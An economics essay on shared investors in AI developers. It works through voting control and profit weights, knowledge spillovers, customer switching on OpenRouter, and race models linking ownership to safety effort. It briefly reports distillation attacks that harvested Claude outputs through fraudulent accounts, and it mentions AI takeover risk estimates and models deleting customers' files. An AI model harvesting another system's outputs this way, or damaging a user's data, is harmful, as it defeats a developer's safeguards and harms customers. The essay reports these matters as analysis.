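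Microsoft is the main exception, with one vote per share and no dominant founder. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each held very roughly 6% to 9% of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in 2025. If control is proportional to shareholdings and the other holders are small and scattered, the standard formula gives Microsoft a λ towards Alphabet close to that of a merged firm. This λ is exaggerated, as in the earlier example of one fund among 900 small shareholders, and does not show that Microsoft competes less hard with Google.

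Index funds will also buy Anthropic as it enters stock-market indexes, which will give Anthropic and Alphabet more shareholders in common. The funds' first holdings will probably be small, because the public offering covered only about 8.5% of Anthropic's shares and most indexes weight a company by the shares available to trade.

### How founder control changes λ

A hypothetical example shows how much the voting rules matter. Two identical AI developers have the same ten investment funds as shareholders, each with 3% of both companies. Each developer's founders own 20% of it and none of its rival. The remaining 50% of each company belongs to small investors who have no stake in the rival and are too scattered to affect the result.

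With one vote per share, each fund has 3% of the control over a developer and 3% of its rival's profit. The ten funds together contribute 10 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.009, to the weight on the rival's profit. They contribute the same amount to the weight on the developer's own profit, and the founders add 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. So λ is 0.009/0.049, or about 0.18.

If the founders instead hold 50.1% of the votes and the other shareholders split the rest in proportion to their shares, the founders' control rises from 20% and each fund's control falls from 3% to about 1.9%. The funds now contribute 0.0056 and the founders 0.1002, so λ falls to 0.0056/0.1058, or about 0.05.

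The result also depends on how much of the company the founders own. In the table, the small investors own whatever the founders do not.

| Founders' stake in their own developer | λ with one vote per share | λ if founders hold 50.1% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Founders who sell shares but keep their votes have less to gain from beating the rival, so the funds' interests count for more. This matters for Anthropic because the founders' special share gives them votes but no claim on profits, so their financial interest comes entirely from the other shares they own.

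Smaller stakes would have much less effect. If each of the ten funds owned 1% of both developers instead of 3%, with the founders at 20%, λ would be about 0.02 with one vote per share and below 0.01 with founder control. The funds' contribution falls to a ninth because their control and their interest in the rival are each a third as large. From what is known, the venture firms' stakes are closer to 1%, so λ would probably not be very high even with dozens of such shared investors.

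Even these low figures may be too high for a company with a majority voter. The formula assigns the funds influence in proportion to their votes, but founders with 50.1% of the votes win every ordinary vote on their own, so λ is zero if only votes matter.

The formula also can't sensibly account for Anthropic's trust. The trustees have control but no stake in either developer, so they add nothing to the weight on either company's profit. λ therefore stays the same however much power the trust has, even if Anthropic's decisions follow the trustees' aims rather than any investor's.

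The lack of votes makes the biggest difference for the large technology companies. Suppose their shares in Anthropic carried votes, control was proportional to shareholdings, and the four companies in the first table were the only holders large enough to count. Anthropic would then put a weight of 0.32 on OpenAI's profit if Amazon completes its investment in OpenAI, or 0.17 if Amazon stops at the first instalment. The founders' shares would lower both figures. Under the actual voting rules, Amazon and Google add nothing to this weight through votes, because their shares have none.

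### Signs of weak influence

Developers have set terms for their investors, which suggests the investors had limited bargaining power. In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later denied under oath that there had been a general ban. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors.

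That condition makes it harder for one investor to steer both companies. The investor can either take an active part in the rival and lose access to information about OpenAI's plans, or keep that access and stay passive at the rival. An investor who does not know what both laboratories are working on cannot easily tell which projects overlap.

The request did not stop investors from backing rival developers. Sound Ventures, one of the first to do so, asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic for permission before it invested in Anthropic. Venture firms present themselves as allies who will help a start-up beat its rivals, and Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* questions where an investor's loyalty lies when it backs both companies. The article treats BlackRock as less of a concern because its many funds would probably buy OpenAI stock if they could, regardless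 of a senior colleague's ties to OpenAI. Personal ties between an asset manager and a developer are therefore weak evidence that anyone coordinates the manager's holdings.

Anthropic also has little immediate need for its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company had $131 billion on hand and was bringing in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The public offering and the private sale then brought in another $117.6 billion before fees. A venture firm can end a drug project by refusing to pay for the next trial, but no single investor could now end a project at Anthropic that way.

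### Signs of strong influence

OpenAI is more exposed to its investors' funding decisions. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion but put in only $15 billion at first, with the other $35 billion subject to conditions. Siegler thinks one condition may be a stock-market listing and another may concern artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined level of broad human-like ability. Either condition would give Amazon some influence over OpenAI's plans without a board seat.

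The technology companies may gain more influence from supplying computing power than from owning shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Besides the payments to Google, Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. In 2023 Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but between January and September 2026 that share was about 44%. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". The suppliers can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

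Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Neither statement is evidence that a supplier has held Anthropic back. A prospectus has to list risks that may never happen, and a supplier that cut off Anthropic would lose one of its largest customers and some of the value of its shares in Anthropic.

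The best-known precedent for an investor steering rivals is SoftBank's role in ride-hailing. In January 2018 the Japanese investment company led a group that bought a large stake in Uber, with SoftBank itself taking about 15% of the company. It already owned part of Grab, Uber's main competitor in Southeast Asia. Rajeev Misra, a SoftBank executive, told the Financial Times that Uber should concentrate on its core markets. Two months later Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for a 27.5% stake in Grab. Singapore's competition authority found that fares there rose by 10% to 15% after the sale and fined both companies.

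Uber might have left anyway. It was losing money in the region and had already sold its Chinese business to a competitor in 2016, before SoftBank invested. But Misra's advice was public, it matched SoftBank's interest as an owner of both companies, and Uber followed it. This episode is more direct evidence than a correlation between shareholdings and prices, though it concerns a decision to leave a market rather than a research programme.

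SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns about 13% of it, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网. SoftBank took a stake of similar size in Uber and gained board seats there, but at OpenAI the Foundation chooses the directors. SoftBank would want OpenAI to yield to another developer only if SoftBank also had a large enough stake in that developer.

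## How far AI developers learn from each other and take each other's business

An investor with real influence over two AI developers could want them to do more research or less, depending on how much one developer's research helps the other (β) and how much of its revenue comes at the other's expense (business stealing). There seems to be no direct estimate of β between AI developers, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 sets rough limits on it. The evidence on business stealing is better.

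### How knowledge spreads

AI developers learn from each other most openly through published research. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) and its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Papers probably account for much of this, but the figure also includes discoveries that several developers made separately.

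Some knowledge stays inside companies. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14% to 18% of the differences in models' scores to which company built them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives several reasons an advance might not spread, such as proprietary data, secret algorithms and techniques that work only with one firm's combination of models and chips.

Staff take some of this private knowledge with them when they change employers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI on the core technology behind ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). How much knowledge spreads this way is unknown, though the differences between companies suggest that not all of it does. Knowledge may also spread through suppliers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing power to Anthropic. Jing, who worked on a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies,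 warns that such a supplier can learn a customer's training schedules and research priorities. This warning is not evidence that SpaceX has passed anything on.

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved. In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation and concluded that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

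Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread knowledge more freely still. They mostly help companies behind the frontier, because the best ones trail the best closed models:

- **General ability.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.
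- **Length of tasks.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in how long a task a model can complete.
- **Cyber skills.** The lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

*How far behind are open models* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private figure may be closer to the real gap.

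Finally, a developer can react to what a rival has achieved or is about to achieve. In late 2022 OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman told staff to fast-track a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later, Reuters reports. OpenAI could hardly have built ChatGPT's technology in two weeks, so the news mainly gave it a reason to hurry, which looks more like preemption than a knowledge spillover.

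### Why a short lag does not prove a large β

The leading developers match each other's models much faster than open-weight models do. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score for each model. The table shows how long each model's score stood before another developer matched it, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Model | Released | First match from another developer | Days |
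|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | 84 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 |

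Each score has a margin of error of several points, which is more than most of the differences between these models, so the exact number of days is unreliable. But matches within weeks are clearly common.

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's release. Both companies had similar chips and the same published research, and may well have made the same advances independently. If so, the lag between their releases would be zero even if β were zero.

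We could infer β if we knew how fast a follower would progress if the leader stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar argument in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computing power, staff and data from what they get from the United States. Two followers can be equally far behind the leader but depend on it to very different degrees.

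*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much a trailing AI developer learns from the leader. The main case assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Gan worked backwards from these assumptions to calculate that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, so this figure is not a measurement. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up after a halt.

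The 81% isn't a value of β either, because it also depends on how much research the leader does. If the leader does ten times as much research as the follower, it supplies 81% of the follower's progress when β is 0.44, but if it does only five times as much, β has to be 0.88.

### How quickly customers move

The most detailed evidence on business stealing comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. Customers can switch models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the revenue of every model sold there between February 2024 and October 2026.

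A typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from other developers, and between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own newer models, depending on how closely a developer's models substitute for each other. This split is estimated from only 28 models, and the 95% range for other developers' part goes as low as 63%.

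Customers also use several models at once. In a sample of 277 applications, a new frontier model typically entered an application's ten most-used models one week after it appeared on the platform. Older models lost share within each application, so their decline does not simply reflect some applications growing faster than others. A frontier model's share of use halved in nine weeks for programming and in about seven months for role-play, but did not fall for translation.

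Developers rarely respond to a new rival by cutting prices. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and increases were as common as cuts on heavily used models. The price of a given level of capability still fell by about 70% a year, because new models offered more capability per dollar. So developers take business from each other mainly by releasing better models, and a higher λ would weaken this kind of competition.

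Price seems to matter less to customers, but the estimates vary widely. *State of AI* (2026) compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but more expensive models also tend to be better. Zhang and colleagues looked at price changes for the same model and found that a 10% cut eventually raised use by about 10%, with a range from 4% to 17%.

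### Growth and lost sales

A model's revenue can hold up while its share falls if the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than just after launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the developers themselves. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the median model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

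The owners of two competing developers still have conflicting interests when the market is growing fast. An investor in both would compare what the older model earned with what it would have earned if the rival had not released a better one. In a market that has grown twelvefold, the older model's revenue can hold steady even if it lost a large amount of business to the rival.

Newcomers can also take most of the growth in AI use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US developers handled 23%, even though customers used them more than before. Their share of revenue would be higher because open models are much cheaper.

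Customers leave individual models faster than they leave developers. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of the total. It stayed ahead by replacing its own models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that decide each month whether to release a new model. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four models a year if they compete and three if they maximise their joint profit, as they would at λ = 1. The simulation leaves out knowledge spillovers, so business stealing alone accounts for the extra release.

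The releases that joint owners would drop may still be worthwhile. A planner who also counted the benefit to customers would have each developer release 12 times a year. This figure leaves out any danger from faster development, which the next section covers.

These figures describe customers who can switch easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts and tested systems probably switch more slowly, and OpenRouter does not include the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. The rates of loss are therefore probably too high for at least part of the market.

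### Several survivors or one lasting winner

Business stealing also depends on whether several developers can earn money at the same time. If they can, the contest resembles Stenbacka and Van Moer's model, in which two firms can both succeed. If one developer's lead becomes permanent, the contest is closer to a patent race.

So far the market looks like the first case. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal firms to about five. Zhang and colleagues found that revenue on OpenRouter was more concentrated, equivalent to about three equal firms, but found no sign that the market was tipping towards one developer.

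When a new release put a developer well ahead of the average of the five leading developers, about 60% of its technical lead was gone a year later. The extra revenue did not measurably decline over that year, although this estimate is imprecise. The estimates also imply that even a small lead is valuable. If three equal developers each had 27% of the market, one that moved slightly ahead would rise to 46%, and one that fell equally far behind would drop to 14%.

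Cheap open-weight models could reduce the profits that all AI developers compete for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that they will turn AI models into a commodity and lower the leading developers' profit margins.

The case for a lasting winner rests on AI speeding up AI research. A developer with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner, and leads that used to fade would grow. In Gan's model, the takeoff to AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months at full speed, but the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished.

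The leader might also keep its best model private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on pacing AI development, assumes that rivals can see a developer's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a developer can build before anyone responds. The lags reported above are all between public models, so they don't rule out the leader having a better private one. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

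Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They doubt that any firm could stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

Past sales cannot settle whether a developer could gain a runaway lead, because such a lead would be a break with the past. Leads have faded so far, and Gan's speeds are assumptions. But a developer spends according to the prize it expects, so its leaders have reason to race now if they believe the next lead could be permanent.

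### Where AI falls on the threshold

In López and Vives's model, shared ownership raises research if β, the fraction of each developer's cost reduction that spills over to each rival, is above 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of developers. The model concerns cost-cutting research, but with linear demand, an improvement that makes each unit worth a dollar more to buyers has the same effect as cutting the cost of each unit by a dollar.

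Most of the evidence is about shares of progress, so the threshold is easier to compare with it as a share. A developer benefits from its own research plus β times each rival's, so at the threshold rivals supply (n − 1)/(2n) of the total, or 40% with five developers.

The figures from Mertens and colleagues give two rough estimates of the actual share:

- **Counting compute as research.** Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5. On a scale where every doubling counts equally, shared progress makes up 19% of the total.
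- **Counting only better methods.** Shared and private techniques contributed about equally to reducing the compute that smaller models needed. Shared progress then makes up about 50%.

The table shows the value of β that each estimate implies if all of the shared progress came from rivals.

| Number of developers | Research threshold for β | Share from rivals at the threshold | β if rivals supply 19% | β if rivals supply 50% |
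|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 33% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 40% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 44% | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The result depends mainly on whether computing power counts as research, and little on the number of developers. In every row, the first estimate is below the threshold and the second is above it. The lower estimate is probably the better guide for deciding on a larger training run, because most of the cost is computing power. The higher estimate may be better for deciding how many researchers to hire.

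Neither estimate is precise. Both include shared progress that comes from universities and a developer's own papers, which overstates what comes from rivals. The lower estimate also has two errors that understate it. First, it assumes that no one benefits from a rival's spending on compute, although distillation and open weights pass on some of the results. Second, the 5,000-fold growth starts from Meta's Llama 2, which was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. If compute at the true frontier grew only 200-fold, the share would be 28%, which is still below the threshold. The data end in March 2025, before most of the models in this section existed.

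The threshold could also change with the products and the shape of demand. If the developers' products are only half as substitutable as identical ones, the threshold for five developers falls to 0.13, which is still above the lower estimate. Convex demand raises the threshold. With five developers and sales that fall by 2% for every 1% rise in price, it is 0.22 at λ = 0 and 0.33 at λ = 0.25, so the higher estimate of 0.25 would exceed the threshold at first but fall below it as shared ownership grew.

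A single β also doesn't show who learns from whom. The best-documented copying is by Chinese developers from American ones, while the shared investors described in the previous section own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic. If research helps DeepSeek, that benefit gives an investor a reason to support the research only if the investor owns part of DeepSeek. β between OpenAI and Anthropic could be much lower than the evidence on distillation suggests.

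### Secrecy

Developers can also change β themselves, which a model with a fixed β leaves out. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. If β is 0.25 among five developers and half of it comes from distillation, a 90% cut in what rivals learn that way would lower β to about 0.14, below the threshold of 0.17.

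A developer has more reason to hide its work when imitators take its customers. A higher λ would weaken that reason, at least for rivals with the same owners. The β observed between developers that compete fiercely may therefore be lower than it would be if shared owners had real influence over them, even if those owners did not arrange any sharing.

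## Safety effort in a race between co-owned developers

A developer can get ahead by doing more research or by taking less care. Testing a model takes time and computing power that could go into building the next one. Shared owners might therefore affect how safe AI models are as well as how soon they are released.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers still build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

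Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, and when e is 0, it values that victory as much as its own.

Enmity is the profit weight seen from the other side. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e relative to its own, and λ measures the same thing for profits, so λ = 1 − e. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

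s = μ / (n(1 − λ)),

up to a maximum of 1. A higher λ makes every team more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but they do not mention shareholdings. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study something closer to shared ownership, a clause under which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. They show that this changes behaviour in the race exactly as lower enmity would, because the winner keeps less and the losers also value the donations.

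If the winner donates half its profit and every developer values a donated dollar at 60 cents, winning is worth 0.8 of the profit to a developer and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.3. Developers then behave as if λ were 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Shared ownership has a similar effect without any donation, since the loser's owners already hold part of the winner.

### Two developers with shared owners

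In a simpler illustration, two equally capable developers choose safety levels s₁ and s₂. Each unit of safety lowers a developer's probability of winning by k, so developer 1 wins with probability ½ − k(s₁ − s₂). A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and λ to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

When the two are level, a little more safety makes a developer's win more valuable, and it wins half the time, so the gain is ½. The cost is k times what the developer loses when its rival wins instead, which is s − λs. Setting the two equal gives

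s = 1 / (2k(1 − λ)),

up to 1. This is the formula from Armstrong and colleagues for two teams, with k = 1/μ. With k = 2, safety is 0.25 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 0.75 or above.

The owners gain from the extra safety because the two developers' combined value equals the chance that the winner is safe. That value doubles as λ rises from 0 to 0.5. When both developers add safety, neither falls behind the other, so they lose nothing. In practice, testing costs money even without a rival, so a merged developer would stop short of complete safety.

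### Information and the number of rivals

The benefit of a higher λ depends heavily on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with μ = 0.5, which matches k = 2.

| λ | Disaster risk if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

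When each team knows only its own capability, λ makes little difference. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose, so it sees little risk in neglecting safety. But if both teams are weak, one of them will still win, having neglected safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. More rivals also usually raise the risk. In the no-information case with μ = 0.5, going from two independent teams to five cuts safety from 0.25 to 0.10, and restoring it would take a λ of 0.6 among the five. More rivals can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

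### Owners of the whole economy

So far, owners lose only the prize if there is a disaster. An investor with shares across the economy could lose much more, because a disaster might also damage banks, retailers and power companies. Let D be that extra loss relative to the prize, weighted in the developer's decisions as its controlling owners would weight it. The owners suffer this loss whichever developer causes the disaster.

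In the illustration, each disaster avoided now saves 1 + D instead of 1, so the gain from a little more safety rises from ½ to ½(1 + D). The cost does not change. When both developers are equally safe, the chance of losing D is the same whoever wins. Safety is therefore

s = (1 + D) / (2k(1 − λ)).

With k = 2 and λ = 0, setting D to 1 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.5, as much as raising λ to 0.5 would. The two changes also have the same effect in the full model with any number of teams, where D lowers effective enmity to (1 − λ)/(1 + D).

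This effect arises only when the developers' owners also hold shares in the wider economy. A venture firm that holds only AI developers loses only the prize in a disaster. The model already includes that loss, so the firm's D is zero, though its ownership may still raise λ. An index fund can raise both D and λ.

Even a small λ can bring a large D. In the earlier example, ten funds each owned 3% of two developers, and founders owned 20% of their own. Suppose the funds also own 3% of every other company and the founders own nothing else. The developer then gives every other company the same weight as its rival, so D is λ times the damage to those companies relative to the prize. If that damage is ten times the prize, the results with k = 2 are:

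| Control of each developer | λ | D | Safety without D | Safety with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Founders hold 50.1% of votes | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

A weight too small to affect rivalry much can still make a developer noticeably more careful, provided the funds' votes influence its decisions. If founders hold a majority of the votes and decide for themselves, both λ and D are zero.

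Diversified owners also hold companies that would benefit from using AI. In the illustration, this gives them another reason to want care, because those companies benefit only if the winner is safe. But delay causes no losses in the illustration. Owners who expect large gains elsewhere in their portfolios could also want AI sooner.

### Harm that no portfolio records

D includes only losses to companies that the owners hold. Someone who owns no shares can lose a job, a home or their life without lowering any investor's returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI systems to create intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that barely affects the stock market.

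Suppose a disaster would do harm worth four times the prize, but only a quarter of that harm falls on companies in the owners' portfolios. D is then 1, and two developers with λ = 0 and k = 2 choose safety of 0.5. If they counted all the harm, they would choose safety of 1.

However, making owners bear all the harm is not necessarily the right correction. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when a firm should release an AI product that may be unsafe. A single firm's choice matches society's interest only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should bear a quarter of the harm. If it bore more, it would be too cautious, because it ignores what customers gain. There is no reason to expect the two shares to match under shared ownership, since the share of harm depends on what else the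 owners hold and the share of benefit depends on how much the developer can charge.

### When the cost of disaster cancels out

A large shared loss does not always restrain a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, each of which can deploy a powerful AI first. If the AI fails, both suffer the same loss regardless of which one deployed it, so the loss does not affect either rival's choice between leading and following.

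For example, suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, the winner takes everything and a disaster would cost each side $100 billion. Each side wants to deploy first if a safe AI is worth more than $20 billion. But with the possible disaster included, deployment is worthwhile for the winner only if a safe AI is worth more than $120 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It widens as the potential disaster grows, because the upper threshold rises while the lower one stays the same.

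Tan's model has no shared owners, and adding them would not remove the suicide region unless λ reached 1. As in Zormpas and Ruble's entry race, putting weight on a rival's profit shrinks the advantage of leading but does not change when that advantage becomes positive. Tan finds that promising the loser a large enough share of the prize would remove the region. Prize-sharing has a different effect because the leader still pays the whole cost of deployment, whereas owners of both rivals share the cost as well as the prize.

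The two models give different results because they describe different decisions. In the safety illustration, D also cancels out of the comparison between winning and losing, but it still matters because a developer can make its own victory safer. In Tan's model, a developer chooses only whether to deploy now, and if it waits, it expects its rival to deploy at once with the same risk. Shared owners with stakes in the wider economy would therefore make developers build a model more carefully without reducing their eagerness to release it first.

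If each developer expects the other to wait, both could use the time for safety research. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable before a race begins, provided the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

### Misjudged risks and distrusted rivals

Owners can act only on the risk they perceive, so underestimating it reduces safety. With k = 2, λ = 0.5 and D = 1, both developers in the illustration choose full safety when everyone judges the probability of disaster correctly. Safety falls to 0.75 if everyone underestimates that probability by a fifth, and to zero if they underestimate it by half. Underestimating the risk makes precautions seem less valuable and winning seem more valuable, and both errors reduce safety.

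Errors of this size are easy to imagine. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and an estimate of 75% for rapid development with almost no safety effort. These figures describe different events, but they vary enough that owners could easily choose one that suits their interests.

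Developers may also disagree about whose victory would be safe. Suppose each thinks its rival is only half as safe as it really is. In the same example, safety falls from 1 to 0.4, close to the 0.25 that independent developers would choose if D were zero. Caring about a rival's profit or the wider economy does little to restrain a developer that expects the rival to cause a disaster.

In Tan's model, such distrust has an even stronger effect. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals gains a "saviour premium" from deploying first, equal to the size of the disaster times the difference in perceived safety, so it deploys sooner the more it fears a disaster. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An investor in several developers has less reason to believe that only one of them is safe, but founders hold most of the power at these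 companies.

### Safety that wins customers

The models above assume that safety always slows a developer down. But customers may prefer a safer product, which lowers the net cost of care, k. In the illustration with λ = 0, lowering k from 2 to 1 doubles safety to 0.5, and at k = 0.5 even independent developers choose full safety.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this pressure. Developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores safety may be found out and lose all its customers. If ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed, its market share against a safe rival rises from half to two thirds. Leaving aside the direct cost of precautions, this raises its current revenue only if the chance of exposure is below one quarter. Even at a higher chance of exposure, a large final prize could make the risk worthwhile.

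Competition on safety also weakens the case for shared ownership. When a developer attracts customers with a safer model, some of them come from its rival, so shared owners could reduce spending on safety that attracts customers, as they could for other research that takes customers from a rival.

Customers mostly reward protection against faults they can see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should bring considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it also argues that frontier developers neglect the research needed to deal with catastrophic risks. A business customer notices when a model deletes its files, but cannot easily compare two models' chances of causing a rare disaster. Customers therefore put the least pressure on developers to prevent such disasters. D is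 also largest for these disasters, so diversified owners would matter most in preventing them.

### When safer developers race faster

Developers may respond to better safety by speeding up. In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety makes fast research less dangerous and so more attractive. When every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule also set the pace of research to maximise joint profit, the chance would fall to about 4%. Owners who pressed only for more safety staff and testing would therefore lose part of the benefit to faster research.

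Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study developers that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to have a negative value on average. In the model, consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. A higher λ might have some of the same effect, though the model does not include partial ownership.

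Shared owners can also want an earlier release. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release a product immediately or test it privately first. A release shows whether the product is safe, and if the two products are similar, the rival learns much about the safety of its own without taking the risk. When private tests are unreliable, each firm may therefore wait for the other to go first, even if releasing both products immediately would maximise joint profit. When tests are reliable and moving first brings a large advantage, competition instead causes premature release. Similar technology makes both problems possible, so a higher λ does not always make firms more cautious.

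### Rivals that watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, whereas real developers can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger of outrunning safety research is low, they race. When it is high, they can hold back to a safe pace, and racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium. When the danger is intermediate, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on expectations.

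Information about rivals helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams were safest when they knew nothing. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if firms can see each other's new capabilities soon enough. A firm in this model loses only its own future profits in a disaster. The paper notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the losses to society. A positive D would make them count the part of those losses that falls on their owners' other companies.

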